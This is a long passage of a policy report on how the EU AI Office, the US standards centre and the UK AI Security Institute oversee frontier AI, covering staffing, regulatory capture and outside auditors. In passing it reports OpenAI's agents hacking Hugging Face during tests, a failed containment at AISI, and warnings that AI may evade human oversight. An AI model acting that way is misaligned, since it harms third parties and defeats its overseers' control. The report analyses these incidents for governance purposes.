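Drawing on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

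The Act may not apply, because it exempts research activities and both breaches happened during tests. Lawyers raised this objection in October, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Bloomberg's sources still think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The disagreement seems to be about when a provider's duty to assess risk begins. If it begins only when a model goes on the market, a company can test an unreleased model carelessly without breaching the AI Act, although other laws, such as those on hacking, might still apply. If the duty also covers how a company handles a powerful model during development, careless testing can itself be a breach. The first reading follows the plain meaning of the exemption, but the second fits the law's purpose better, since Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents hacked in July,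 was not a participant in anyone's research. Timing is also a problem, because the hack happened after the duties took effect but before the office could enforce them.

A ruling for the companies would matter well beyond these two cases. Of the three bodies, only the AI Office could compel companies to explain how they use unreleased models to build the next ones. If the exemption covers everything before release, the office could use its powers only after much of the risk had passed or had already caused harm.

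### Whether the AI Office can use its powers

There is no evidence yet that the office can evaluate a frontier model under Article 92 at short notice. AISI, with far more technical staff, needed five months to build one of its cyber ranges. Christoph thinks that the AI Office is badly under-resourced for its task and that the pool of qualified outside evaluators is even smaller. He cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind November's open letter. The report recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the safety unit in June 2026.

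The office's workload may grow faster than its staff. As proposed, the amendment that delayed the high-risk rules would also make the office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. The office would also supervise AI built into very large online platforms.

The Commission has shown elsewhere that it can act against big technology companies. The rules for very large platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, took effect in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, and cases against TikTok, Meta and others followed. Christoph notes that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but that platforms took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions. However, the team behind those cases was larger, had years of experience from competition law, and did not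 need to work out what a frontier model can do.

The AI Act requires national authorities to be independent, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which has political aims. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the EU hopes to persuade a weakened President Trump to support a global pact on AI. Fining two of America's leading AI companies might make that harder. There is no public evidence that such concerns have slowed the office down, and the preparations for formal investigations suggest that they haven't.

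### The American centre

The Biden administration created CAISSI as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration reorganised it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

Its leadership has changed just as often. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. It picked someone else while he was still completing the formalities of joining, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The Associated Press says the department hired and fired its director within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, according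 to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations in June. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, ordered the halt until the government had implemented the president's 2 June executive order on AI security. The executive order moved evaluation towards a classified process under the national security agencies. The Standing also says that the centre had already published more than 40 evaluations. That is a lot for such a small body, and the count may include tests that it never made public.

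Some of the pressure to resume publishing came from the president's own party. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June about reports of the halt. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), presents publication as a way to keep America competitive. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre had still not resumed publishing by November, although its partner Scale AI has published their joint DualChem test.

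In early November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials. Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, or soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

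Both readings are plausible. A centre with $10 million and no permanent director would benefit from a powerful patron, and a finding that reaches the president's staff may have more effect than one published on a website. However, outsiders can no longer read the findings, which is how they would normally judge whether a patron had softened them. Secrecy might be justified for instructions that help someone attack a power grid, but it is harder to justify for overall scores, which AISI publishes for similar tests.

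The Associated Press contrasts CAISSI with the US road safety regulator, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISSI sets no binding standards for AI models, and its tests are voluntary for companies. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

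### AISI and its borrowed access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of personal contacts with the companies it tests. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, and he announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It had no statutory power over the developers, who let it test their models voluntarily.

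In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1, for pre-release testing. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of such tests. The first reports made this look like Anthropic's own decision. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that Washington alone would review future frontier models.

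Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. If The Standing is right about who ordered the June halt, Cairncross had a part in both stopping CAISSI's publications and delaying AISI's access. For some weeks, then, neither institute could tell the public anything about Mythos 5.1 from its own pre-release tests.

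On 12 October the British government announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, credited close work with the US government. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). AISI has used its access at least once since, testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

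### Britain's plans, and the argument over AISI's role

The restored access was one of several measures that day. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which government teams used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in public systems. The Cabinet Office promises to extend this work. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are also working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

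The legal measures are less definite. The government will consider whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI-related risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. It will also look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It plans to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests that at least some of the duties would fall on companies such as the grid operator, not on the model's developer. Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks, but he had no legal power to make them comply.

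On 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a letter on self-improving AI, which he took to a parliamentary committee the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the committee's exchange with him. The directors warned that AI systems may outgrow people's means of supervising them if nothing changes, but said they were highly uncertain about this and about how far self-improvement would go. A civil service body rarely gives a prime minister such a stark warning, and the stated uncertainty makes it more credible.

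Burnham answered with four principles. People must be able to control AI at every level and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the laboratories, must be able to check whether developers are managing the risks. Governments should seek the greatest benefit from AI while reducing its dangers. He offered these principles to start an international conversation, not as a bill. According to The Straits Times, he wants an agreement among the G20, whose leaders he will host in Manchester in November 2027, but he accepted that the world could not wait that long.

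Independent checking would go beyond what AISI can do now. Liam Byrne, a committee member, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published work on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the laboratories were worried about the pace and wanted governments to intervene. But a company can want guardrails and still object to a particular disclosure, so its general support is a poor substitute for a duty to disclose.

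Whether AISI should become a regulator or support one is now an open question in British politics. Taylor (2026) asks in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* for minimum standards of reliability, transparency and safety for models. Britain plans to rebuild its public services on models from a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, and a weakness in those models could affect all of the services.

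There is a reasonable case for leaving AISI as it is, because companies may speak more freely to researchers than to inspectors who can fine them, and AISI has learned a great deal this way. But in September, good relations with Anthropic did not protect AISI's access once the White House objected, which weakens that case. A separate regulator could hold the legal powers and ask AISI for technical advice, which might preserve some of the trust, though the regulator would need enough technical staff of its own to understand that advice.

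### What each body lacks

AISI has the staff and, by government standards, the money it needs, but it has no legal powers, so its access is not guaranteed. It is also a research organisation inside a ministry and lacks the formal independence that EU law requires of national regulators. However, it regularly publishes its results, including an account of its own failed containment. This gives outsiders some protection against political pressure and lets the energy regulator read the results without permission.

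CAISI is short of money, and it lacks a stable director and the freedom to publish unwelcome results. Money would be the easiest problem to fix, since raising its budget to AISI's level would cost about $70 million a year, a trivial sum for the US government. More money would not fix the other two problems, however, and they may make specialists hesitate to join.

The AI Office's main shortage is skilled staff, as it has too few to match its powers. It may also lack the power to examine what happens before release, depending on the research exemption. It could hire more evaluators or use outside ones, but it will not know how many it needs until it carries out a full evaluation.

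British and European regulators would also have little power over companies that do not yet sell in their markets. They can make testing a condition of sale there, but Anthropic, for example, initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. The US government has more direct control over releases. Earlier in 2026 it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. However, the US centre that should be able to tell the government which releases are worrying is small, with a $10 million budget and an acting director who has another job.

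## Why do governments struggle to hire AI experts, and what helps?

In 2025 the EU AI Office planned to add 35 people by the end of the year and was struggling to find them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office advertised jobs at between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, while technical staff at top AI companies could easily get seven-figure packages and, in some cases, hundreds of millions of dollars. EU officials pay very little tax, but their take-home pay is still far lower.

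Governments also hire slowly. Hiring at the AI Office took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. AI companies normally take one week from application to first day of work, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Ordinary US federal hiring takes about 100 days, and a security clearance takes two to six months or more, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

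The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small. Many of them move to the United States for higher pay or prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. The office might be able to work around any one of these constraints, but it has to deal with all of them at once and find people who will take a large pay cut.

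The office had few senior technical posts, and they stayed empty for a long time. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the following autumn the office still had neither a lead scientific adviser nor a head of its safety unit. It has since appointed an adviser. The vacancies probably made junior hiring harder too, because researchers care about who will direct their work.

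The labour market explains only part of the delay. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, complained that the office published its first call for legal and policy staff only in December 2024, a year after negotiators agreed the law. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, blamed a lack of ambition at the Commission.

### What AISI did differently

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff a normal civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which lets it pay specialists more without raising the pay of every other official in the same grade. An advert for research scientists listed three levels. The lowest offered a base salary of £42,495 and an allowance of at least £42,505, which doubled the pay, and the highest offered a total of between £125,000 and £135,000. Below the senior leaders, pay stops at £145,000, or about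 $195,000, according to The Star. That is well above the AI Office's range but still a fraction of what AI companies pay.

British law normally requires the civil service to recruit through fair and open competition, but the Civil Service Commission can grant exceptions. In 2024 it tried out "Class Approvals" with AISI, which let the institute appoint a small number of people to specified types of role without a full competition, as long as it gave them technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored how AISI used these approvals and allowed more of them as the institute's reporting improved. It has since extended the approach to other organisations. The Commission also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior grades, so outsiders can check for favouritism.

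The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Security vetting still makes some posts harder to fill. The most common clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten, so a researcher who has just moved there may be unable to work on the most secret material.

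People have given up multimillion-dollar packages to join AISI, which offers them unreleased models to study, plenty of computing power and the chance to influence policy. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director at AISI and later became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalls checking the technical wording of an international agreement within days of arriving. He had expected to give up research for policy advice, but later decided he had underestimated how much useful research people could do outside AI companies. He also found that the government gave AISI more freedom as it produced results.

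A researcher can also reach the top of AISI without becoming an administrator. Its chief research officer and director are equal co-leaders, according to another of its adverts.

Other governments could copy the allowance, the monitored exceptions and the open nationality rule for technical posts, although the EU would have to change its staff rules. They would find it harder to make the work as attractive. An energy regulator can't offer early access to frontier models or regular meetings with the prime minister's advisers. It could offer engineers access to records of AI agents running a real grid, which few laboratories have, but that would appeal to fewer people.

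The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not solved the problem at senior level. Irving left in 2026, for family reasons, to start a non-profit in California, and the institute now lists Yarin Gal as a former research director. In October 2026 it was inviting interest in a research director job. It also advertised for a pay specialist whose goals included "improved clarity and momentum on senior pay".

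### America's hiring drive, and what happened to the recruits

President Biden ordered a "National AI Talent Surge" in October 2023, and the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *The AI Talent Surge* (2024) reported on its progress the following April. By then agencies had hired more than 150 AI experts, and applications for AI and related jobs had more than doubled, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024). Lawfare reports that the total had reached 250 by October 2024 and that the government planned to hire more than 500 others over the next year. Many qualified people were evidently willing to work for government pay.

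In April 2025, Bennett reported in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that the Trump administration had quickly pushed out most of the AI experts hired under Biden. Angelica Quirarte, who had helped hire about 250 of them, estimated that 10%, or roughly 25 people, remained.

Agencies can dismiss federal employees more easily during their initial probationary period, and many AI experts were still in theirs when the mass dismissals began in February 2025, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). Others had fixed-term contracts. The administration also abolished 18F, a team that built digital services for other agencies, and planned to dismiss 497 probationary staff at the standards agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), an official audit, confirms that many agencies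 reduced their probationary staff after January 2025.

In December 2025 the same administration launched the US Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at $150,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). By May 2026 agencies had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 in mid-November, half the target, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

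The Tech Force used a legal route that avoids the usual ranking of applicants, and the May figures suggest that much of the delay came after selection. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained of lengthy onboarding. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote in a post that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and his agency temporarily put him on leave for it. In August the government's personnel office told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of external hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

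The 500 engineers add less to AI oversight than might be expected from their number. LawAI points out that the programme focuses on modernising government computer systems and adopting AI, and that its list of projects does not include testing frontier models. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from CAISSI to the White House. The centre is small, so losing them would noticeably reduce its capacity.

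### Borrowed staff, panels and a shared pool

Higher pay helps governments hire experts who are willing to take a pay cut, as long as the cut isn't unreasonably large. AISI's experience suggests that Britain can recruit at least a hundred such people. Higher pay won't attract those who want the market rate, which no government is likely to offer.

Experts on secondments and fellowships bring current knowledge into government, but they take it with them when they leave. Brookings adds that permanent officials who dislike a change can wait for the temporary experts to go. LawAI recommends letting fellows who finish their programme move into permanent federal jobs without competing again, and sending some officials to work in companies for a year or two. Fellowships can also fail because they are badly run. In the last ten years of an older American scheme, the Presidential Management Fellows,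 on average half of the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies hired slowly and had to pay an $8,000 premium for each finalist they hired.

Expert panels are cheap and quick to set up. A panel could tell the energy regulator whether a test method is sound, but its members won't read an agent's logs every week. A panel's advice also depends on who its members are. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel from the Canadian research institute Mila, describes an EU expert group on AI that had four ethicists among its 52 members. The group removed from its guidelines the idea of "red lines" for autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight".

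A shared pool of AI specialists suits regulators that need their help but not often enough to employ a team. *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a study by The Alan Turing Institute for the British government, drew on interviews with staff at large and small regulators and found that both had much the same gaps in skills, coordination and money. It proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, which would track how regulated companies use AI, look for gaps in the rules, train staff, build shared tools and help regulators to share experts. Joining would be voluntary. A politically independent institution would run the hub, and the government would have to help pay for it.

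If the energy, medicines and aviation regulators each need someone to test AI agents for ten weeks a year, none of them can justify a full-time post, but together they could keep one specialist busy for most of the year. A shared hub with more members could employ a team, and having colleagues would make the job easier to fill. Each regulator would still need someone of its own to frame the questions and use the answers. If several regulators had an emergency in the same week, some would have to wait. Even so, sharing specialists looks like the best option for sector regulators, most of which will never be able to recruit as AISI does.

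Training existing staff helps because they already know the sector and have chosen public service. Training can give an inspector enough knowledge to question a test report, though not to run a difficult evaluation. LawAI suggests letting other federal technologists take the training that companies provide for the Tech Force. That would be sensible for officials who build software, but riskier for those who regulate the companies, because they would learn from the companies what counts as normal practice. A shared hub could teach the same material without that problem.

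Regulators can also use AI. The energy regulator might have a model read millions of switching records and flag unusual ones for an engineer, who would otherwise see only a sample. Someone must still check what the model misses, and if the regulator's tool and the grid agent run on the same underlying model, both may miss the same problems. AI could also speed up recruitment. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports guidance that AI tools for evaluating job applicants probably don't need the stricter risk checks required for some government uses of AI. Faster evaluation won't help much if the delay comes from security clearances and onboarding.

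### Paying for reviewers with the industry's money

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found another way to pay for expertise. Since 1992 it has charged drug companies fees to fund reviews of their applications, which let it hire hundreds more reviewers. In return it agreed to meet deadlines for those reviews. In 1997 Congress shortened the deadline for a standard review to 10 months and kept the deadline for priority drugs at six, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

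The FDA is not legally required to meet these deadlines, but its authority to collect the fees expires periodically, and Congress has tied renewal to how well the agency meets the deadlines. By 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on reviews of new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If the FDA had kept missing its deadlines, it would therefore have put many of its reviewers' jobs at risk.

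The bargain sped up reviews, cutting the average time from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Patients got useful drugs sooner, a benefit that critics of the fees sometimes overlook.

Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and two colleagues studied whether FDA review deadlines led to more safety problems. They examined 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them in the two months before a deadline. Of those 97, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the rest. Such problems included withdrawal from the market and "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label. A plausible explanation is that reviewers running out of time approved drugs with questions still open.

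These percentages are based on only about 14 drugs in the first group and six in the second, so a few errors could change the result. Carpenter admitted in July 2008 that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, though he said the FDA had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the rate for the other drugs rose to 5% in the corrected analysis, but drugs approved near the deadline still did worse.

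A 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues drew a sharper challenge. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the follow-up omitted obvious confounding variables and contained clear data errors. Confounding is a serious worry here because a drug with a difficult safety record may both take longer to review and cause more problems later, whatever the deadline.

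Carpenter's finding concerns deadlines, which a government could also impose on an agency funded entirely by taxes, so it doesn't establish Von Knebel's claim that dependence on fees has increased safety withdrawals. The fees matter because they gave the FDA a financial reason to meet the deadlines. An AI regulator could avoid that incentive by charging every large provider an annual levy, set by the legislature for several years and unrelated to how fast the regulator approves anything. The industry would probably resist a levy that didn't speed up approvals.

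### How a regulator comes to think like the industry

Von Knebel divides regulatory capture, which rarely requires a bribe, into capture through money, culture and information. Capture through money can involve campaign donations or the prospect of a well-paid job. Cultural capture happens when officials see people in the industry as members of their own group, defer to their status or feel loyal to them after years of working together. Information capture happens when a company overwhelms a regulator with complex material or shows it only the favourable parts. The seller of a grid agent could do either, by sending thousands of pages of logs a week before the decision or by leaving out the test runs that went badly.

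A regulator with too few experts is more exposed to all of this because it has to rely on the companies for explanations and sometimes for staff. Hiring from industry therefore reduces capture in some ways and contributes to it in others. A former laboratory engineer is more likely to notice that the bad runs are missing, but more likely to believe an old colleague who says they don't matter.

The evidence on staff who move between regulators and companies is mixed. Some studies that von Knebel cites find that companies often prefer to hire officials who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness shows that they know the subject. This would give officials who want such jobs a reason to become experts. Other evidence suggests that commissioners who later joined the industry became more supportive of it in their final year in office. Both could be true, since an official might build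 a reputation over several years and soften only when they have a particular employer in mind. If so, two-year terms are a poor design, because officials would spend half of each term in their final year.

Governments can require officials to sell their shares, bar them from decisions about former employers, or impose a cooling-off period before they join a company they oversaw. Each safeguard makes recruitment harder. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, when the company was worth about $4 billion. By May 2026 its valuation was heading for $900 billion, according to The Star, and Hogarth called the choice "expensive".

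The Tech Force made the opposite choice and lets engineering managers on leave from companies such as Meta and Palantir keep their shares. Fortune (2026) reports that Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, promised guardrails against conflicts of interest. Federal law also bars employees from taking part in official decisions that would directly affect their own finances. A manager who holds Meta shares can therefore modernise the tax agency's computers without much difficulty, but can't help decide whether Meta's newest model is safe. At a regulator, that rule would exclude borrowed staff from the cases where their knowledge is most useful.

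Cooling-off periods are especially costly in AI because of the pay gap. A specialist who earns £145,000 a year at AISI makes £290,000 in two years. If a one-year ban then kept that person out of a job worth $1 million, they would lose more than the government had paid them in total. A narrower ban, covering only companies whose models the person had tested, would hardly help because there are so few leading laboratories. The government could pay people during the ban, which would be expensive per person but would cost far less than a captured regulator.

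Some protections don't restrict anyone's career. Peru's energy and telecommunications regulators publish a table of the comments they receive on a proposed rule, with their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Canada's energy regulator pays individuals and non-profit groups to prepare evidence for its hearings, so that companies aren't the only ones making detailed submissions. Both practices still depend on skilled staff, because an official who publicly rejects a company's technical objection has to understand it well enough to explain why it is wrong.

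## Can outside assessors do the checking for the government?

A regulator that cannot hire enough AI specialists can let outside assessors do the testing and concentrate on supervising them. In the grid case, the energy regulator would set a standard for the agent, an assessor would check the agent against it, and an official would read the report. Governments already rely on outside assessors for aircraft, medical devices and company accounts. These arrangements differ mainly in who chooses the assessor, who pays and who can overrule the result.

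| | Company staff acting for the regulator | Licensed private assessors | Publicly funded laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The company, under rules the regulator sets | Usually the company, from those the state has authorised | The government |
| Who pays | The company, as employer | The company, as client | Taxpayers |
| Who can overrule | The regulator, if it notices a problem | The authority that grants and withdraws licences, or the one that polices the market | The agency that takes the final decision |
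| Example | Boeing engineers representing the US aviation regulator | EU notified bodies | US federally funded research centres |

The seller's own engineers would know the grid agent best and could start immediately, but the seller decides whether to promote them. A licensed assessor has other clients and a reputation to protect, though the seller can switch to a more lenient one. A public laboratory doesn't need the seller's money, but it would have to compete for a small pool of specialists.

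### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157, and regulators then grounded the aircraft, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*.

Flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both crashes. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The House Transportation Committee (2020) explained that in each case a single sensor failed and wrongly showed a high angle, and the pilots could not counteract the software's response. Every 737 MAX has two of these sensors, but Boeing designed MCAS to rely on one. This violated a long-standing engineering principle and a requirement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

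The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing, whose employees checked designs on the FAA's behalf while staying on Boeing's payroll. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing self-certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees felt undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who objected.

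The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. The transport department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Yet AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. The FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing model of aircraft.

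Delegation was not the only cause. Boeing also concealed information, and it might have misled a larger team of public officials too. But a person without rare expertise can ask what happens if the sensor fails, as long as they know the software relies on only one and they don't work for the company selling the aircraft. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protections for whistleblowers.

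### The implants that passed inspection

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants across Europe and beyond. EU law required a notified body to approve its quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to do this. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents.

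TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not test the implants or examine the company's business records, which could have shown what silicone PIP was buying. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants, and many later had them removed. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

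When a German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of medical devices.

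Boeing's in-house checkers and PIP's outside checkers could both follow the official procedure and still miss the danger. The PIP case is probably more worrying for AI, because TÜV Rheinland was the kind of independent assessor that most AI proposals recommend, yet it assessed what PIP chose to show it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. An AI auditor today is therefore in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was. The seller of a grid agent could give the assessor a specially prepared version and install a different one in the control room. The assessor would have to test the installed version to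 catch this, much as an inspector could have cut open an implant from a hospital shelf.

### A market for regulators

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious use of private assessors in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, which could be businesses or non-profits. AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of them. Each private regulator would develop its own methods, such as tests, monitoring tools or complaint procedures, and the government would judge the regulator by its results.

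For the grid agent, the government might set a maximum rate of dangerous switching errors. One private regulator might monitor every command live, and another might require an interlock. The seller could choose whichever regulator was cheaper or easier to work with. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later statement of the idea, specifies that private regulators should not compete on how well they achieve public goals, since all of them must meet the government's targets. The government would need enough expertise to judge their results and a realistic threat to withdraw their licences.

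Judging private regulators by their results might work well for road safety, where officials have thousands of accidents to count, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose an ineffective regulator's clients cause a regional blackout once every five years on average. There would be about a two-in-three chance of no blackouts over any two years, so the government couldn't tell that regulator from a good one by its results. Officials would have to examine its methods, which is the work they had hoped to delegate.

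Paying the private regulators well does not solve this by itself. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model in which AI companies and private regulators adapt to each other's behaviour. In the model, if the government rewards regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how closely the regulators are looking, and the regulators lose their reason to improve. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have caught. But the government can withhold the reward only once it finds out what they missed, so TÜV Rheinland would have kept its reward until 2010.

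### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and a developer could choose one to certify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed when a customer misused the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages in the usual way.

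Ball would have these bodies examine the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, because developers change their models almost weekly. This would cover the careless testing behind the summer's incidents, which assessors would miss by inspecting only the released product. Several bodies could also try different approaches, which makes sense while nobody knows which works best.

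The bargain gives companies a reason to accept scrutiny even though no law forces them to. But it also weakens another check. If criminals used a certified model to attack the grid, the operator might be unable to recover its losses from the developer, even if the certifier had done a poor job. Developers would also have a reason to pick the least demanding certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on a government that can recognise a bad certificate.

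### What the states have enacted

California considered a similar bargain. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that an early version of Senate Bill 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models. Courts would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless someone proved otherwise. Legislators dropped the presumption, and in August 2026 they also dropped a planned state commission and the instruction to write minimum standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those cuts but still called the framework premature.

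The version that became law on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, which gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to hire one, and those that do may pay it the market rate as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

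A companion law sets up a register of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bans unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the enacted version stops them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

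Supervising auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals the annual budget of the federal testing centre.

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The requirement will apply from January 2028 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the penalty alone is a weak deterrent.

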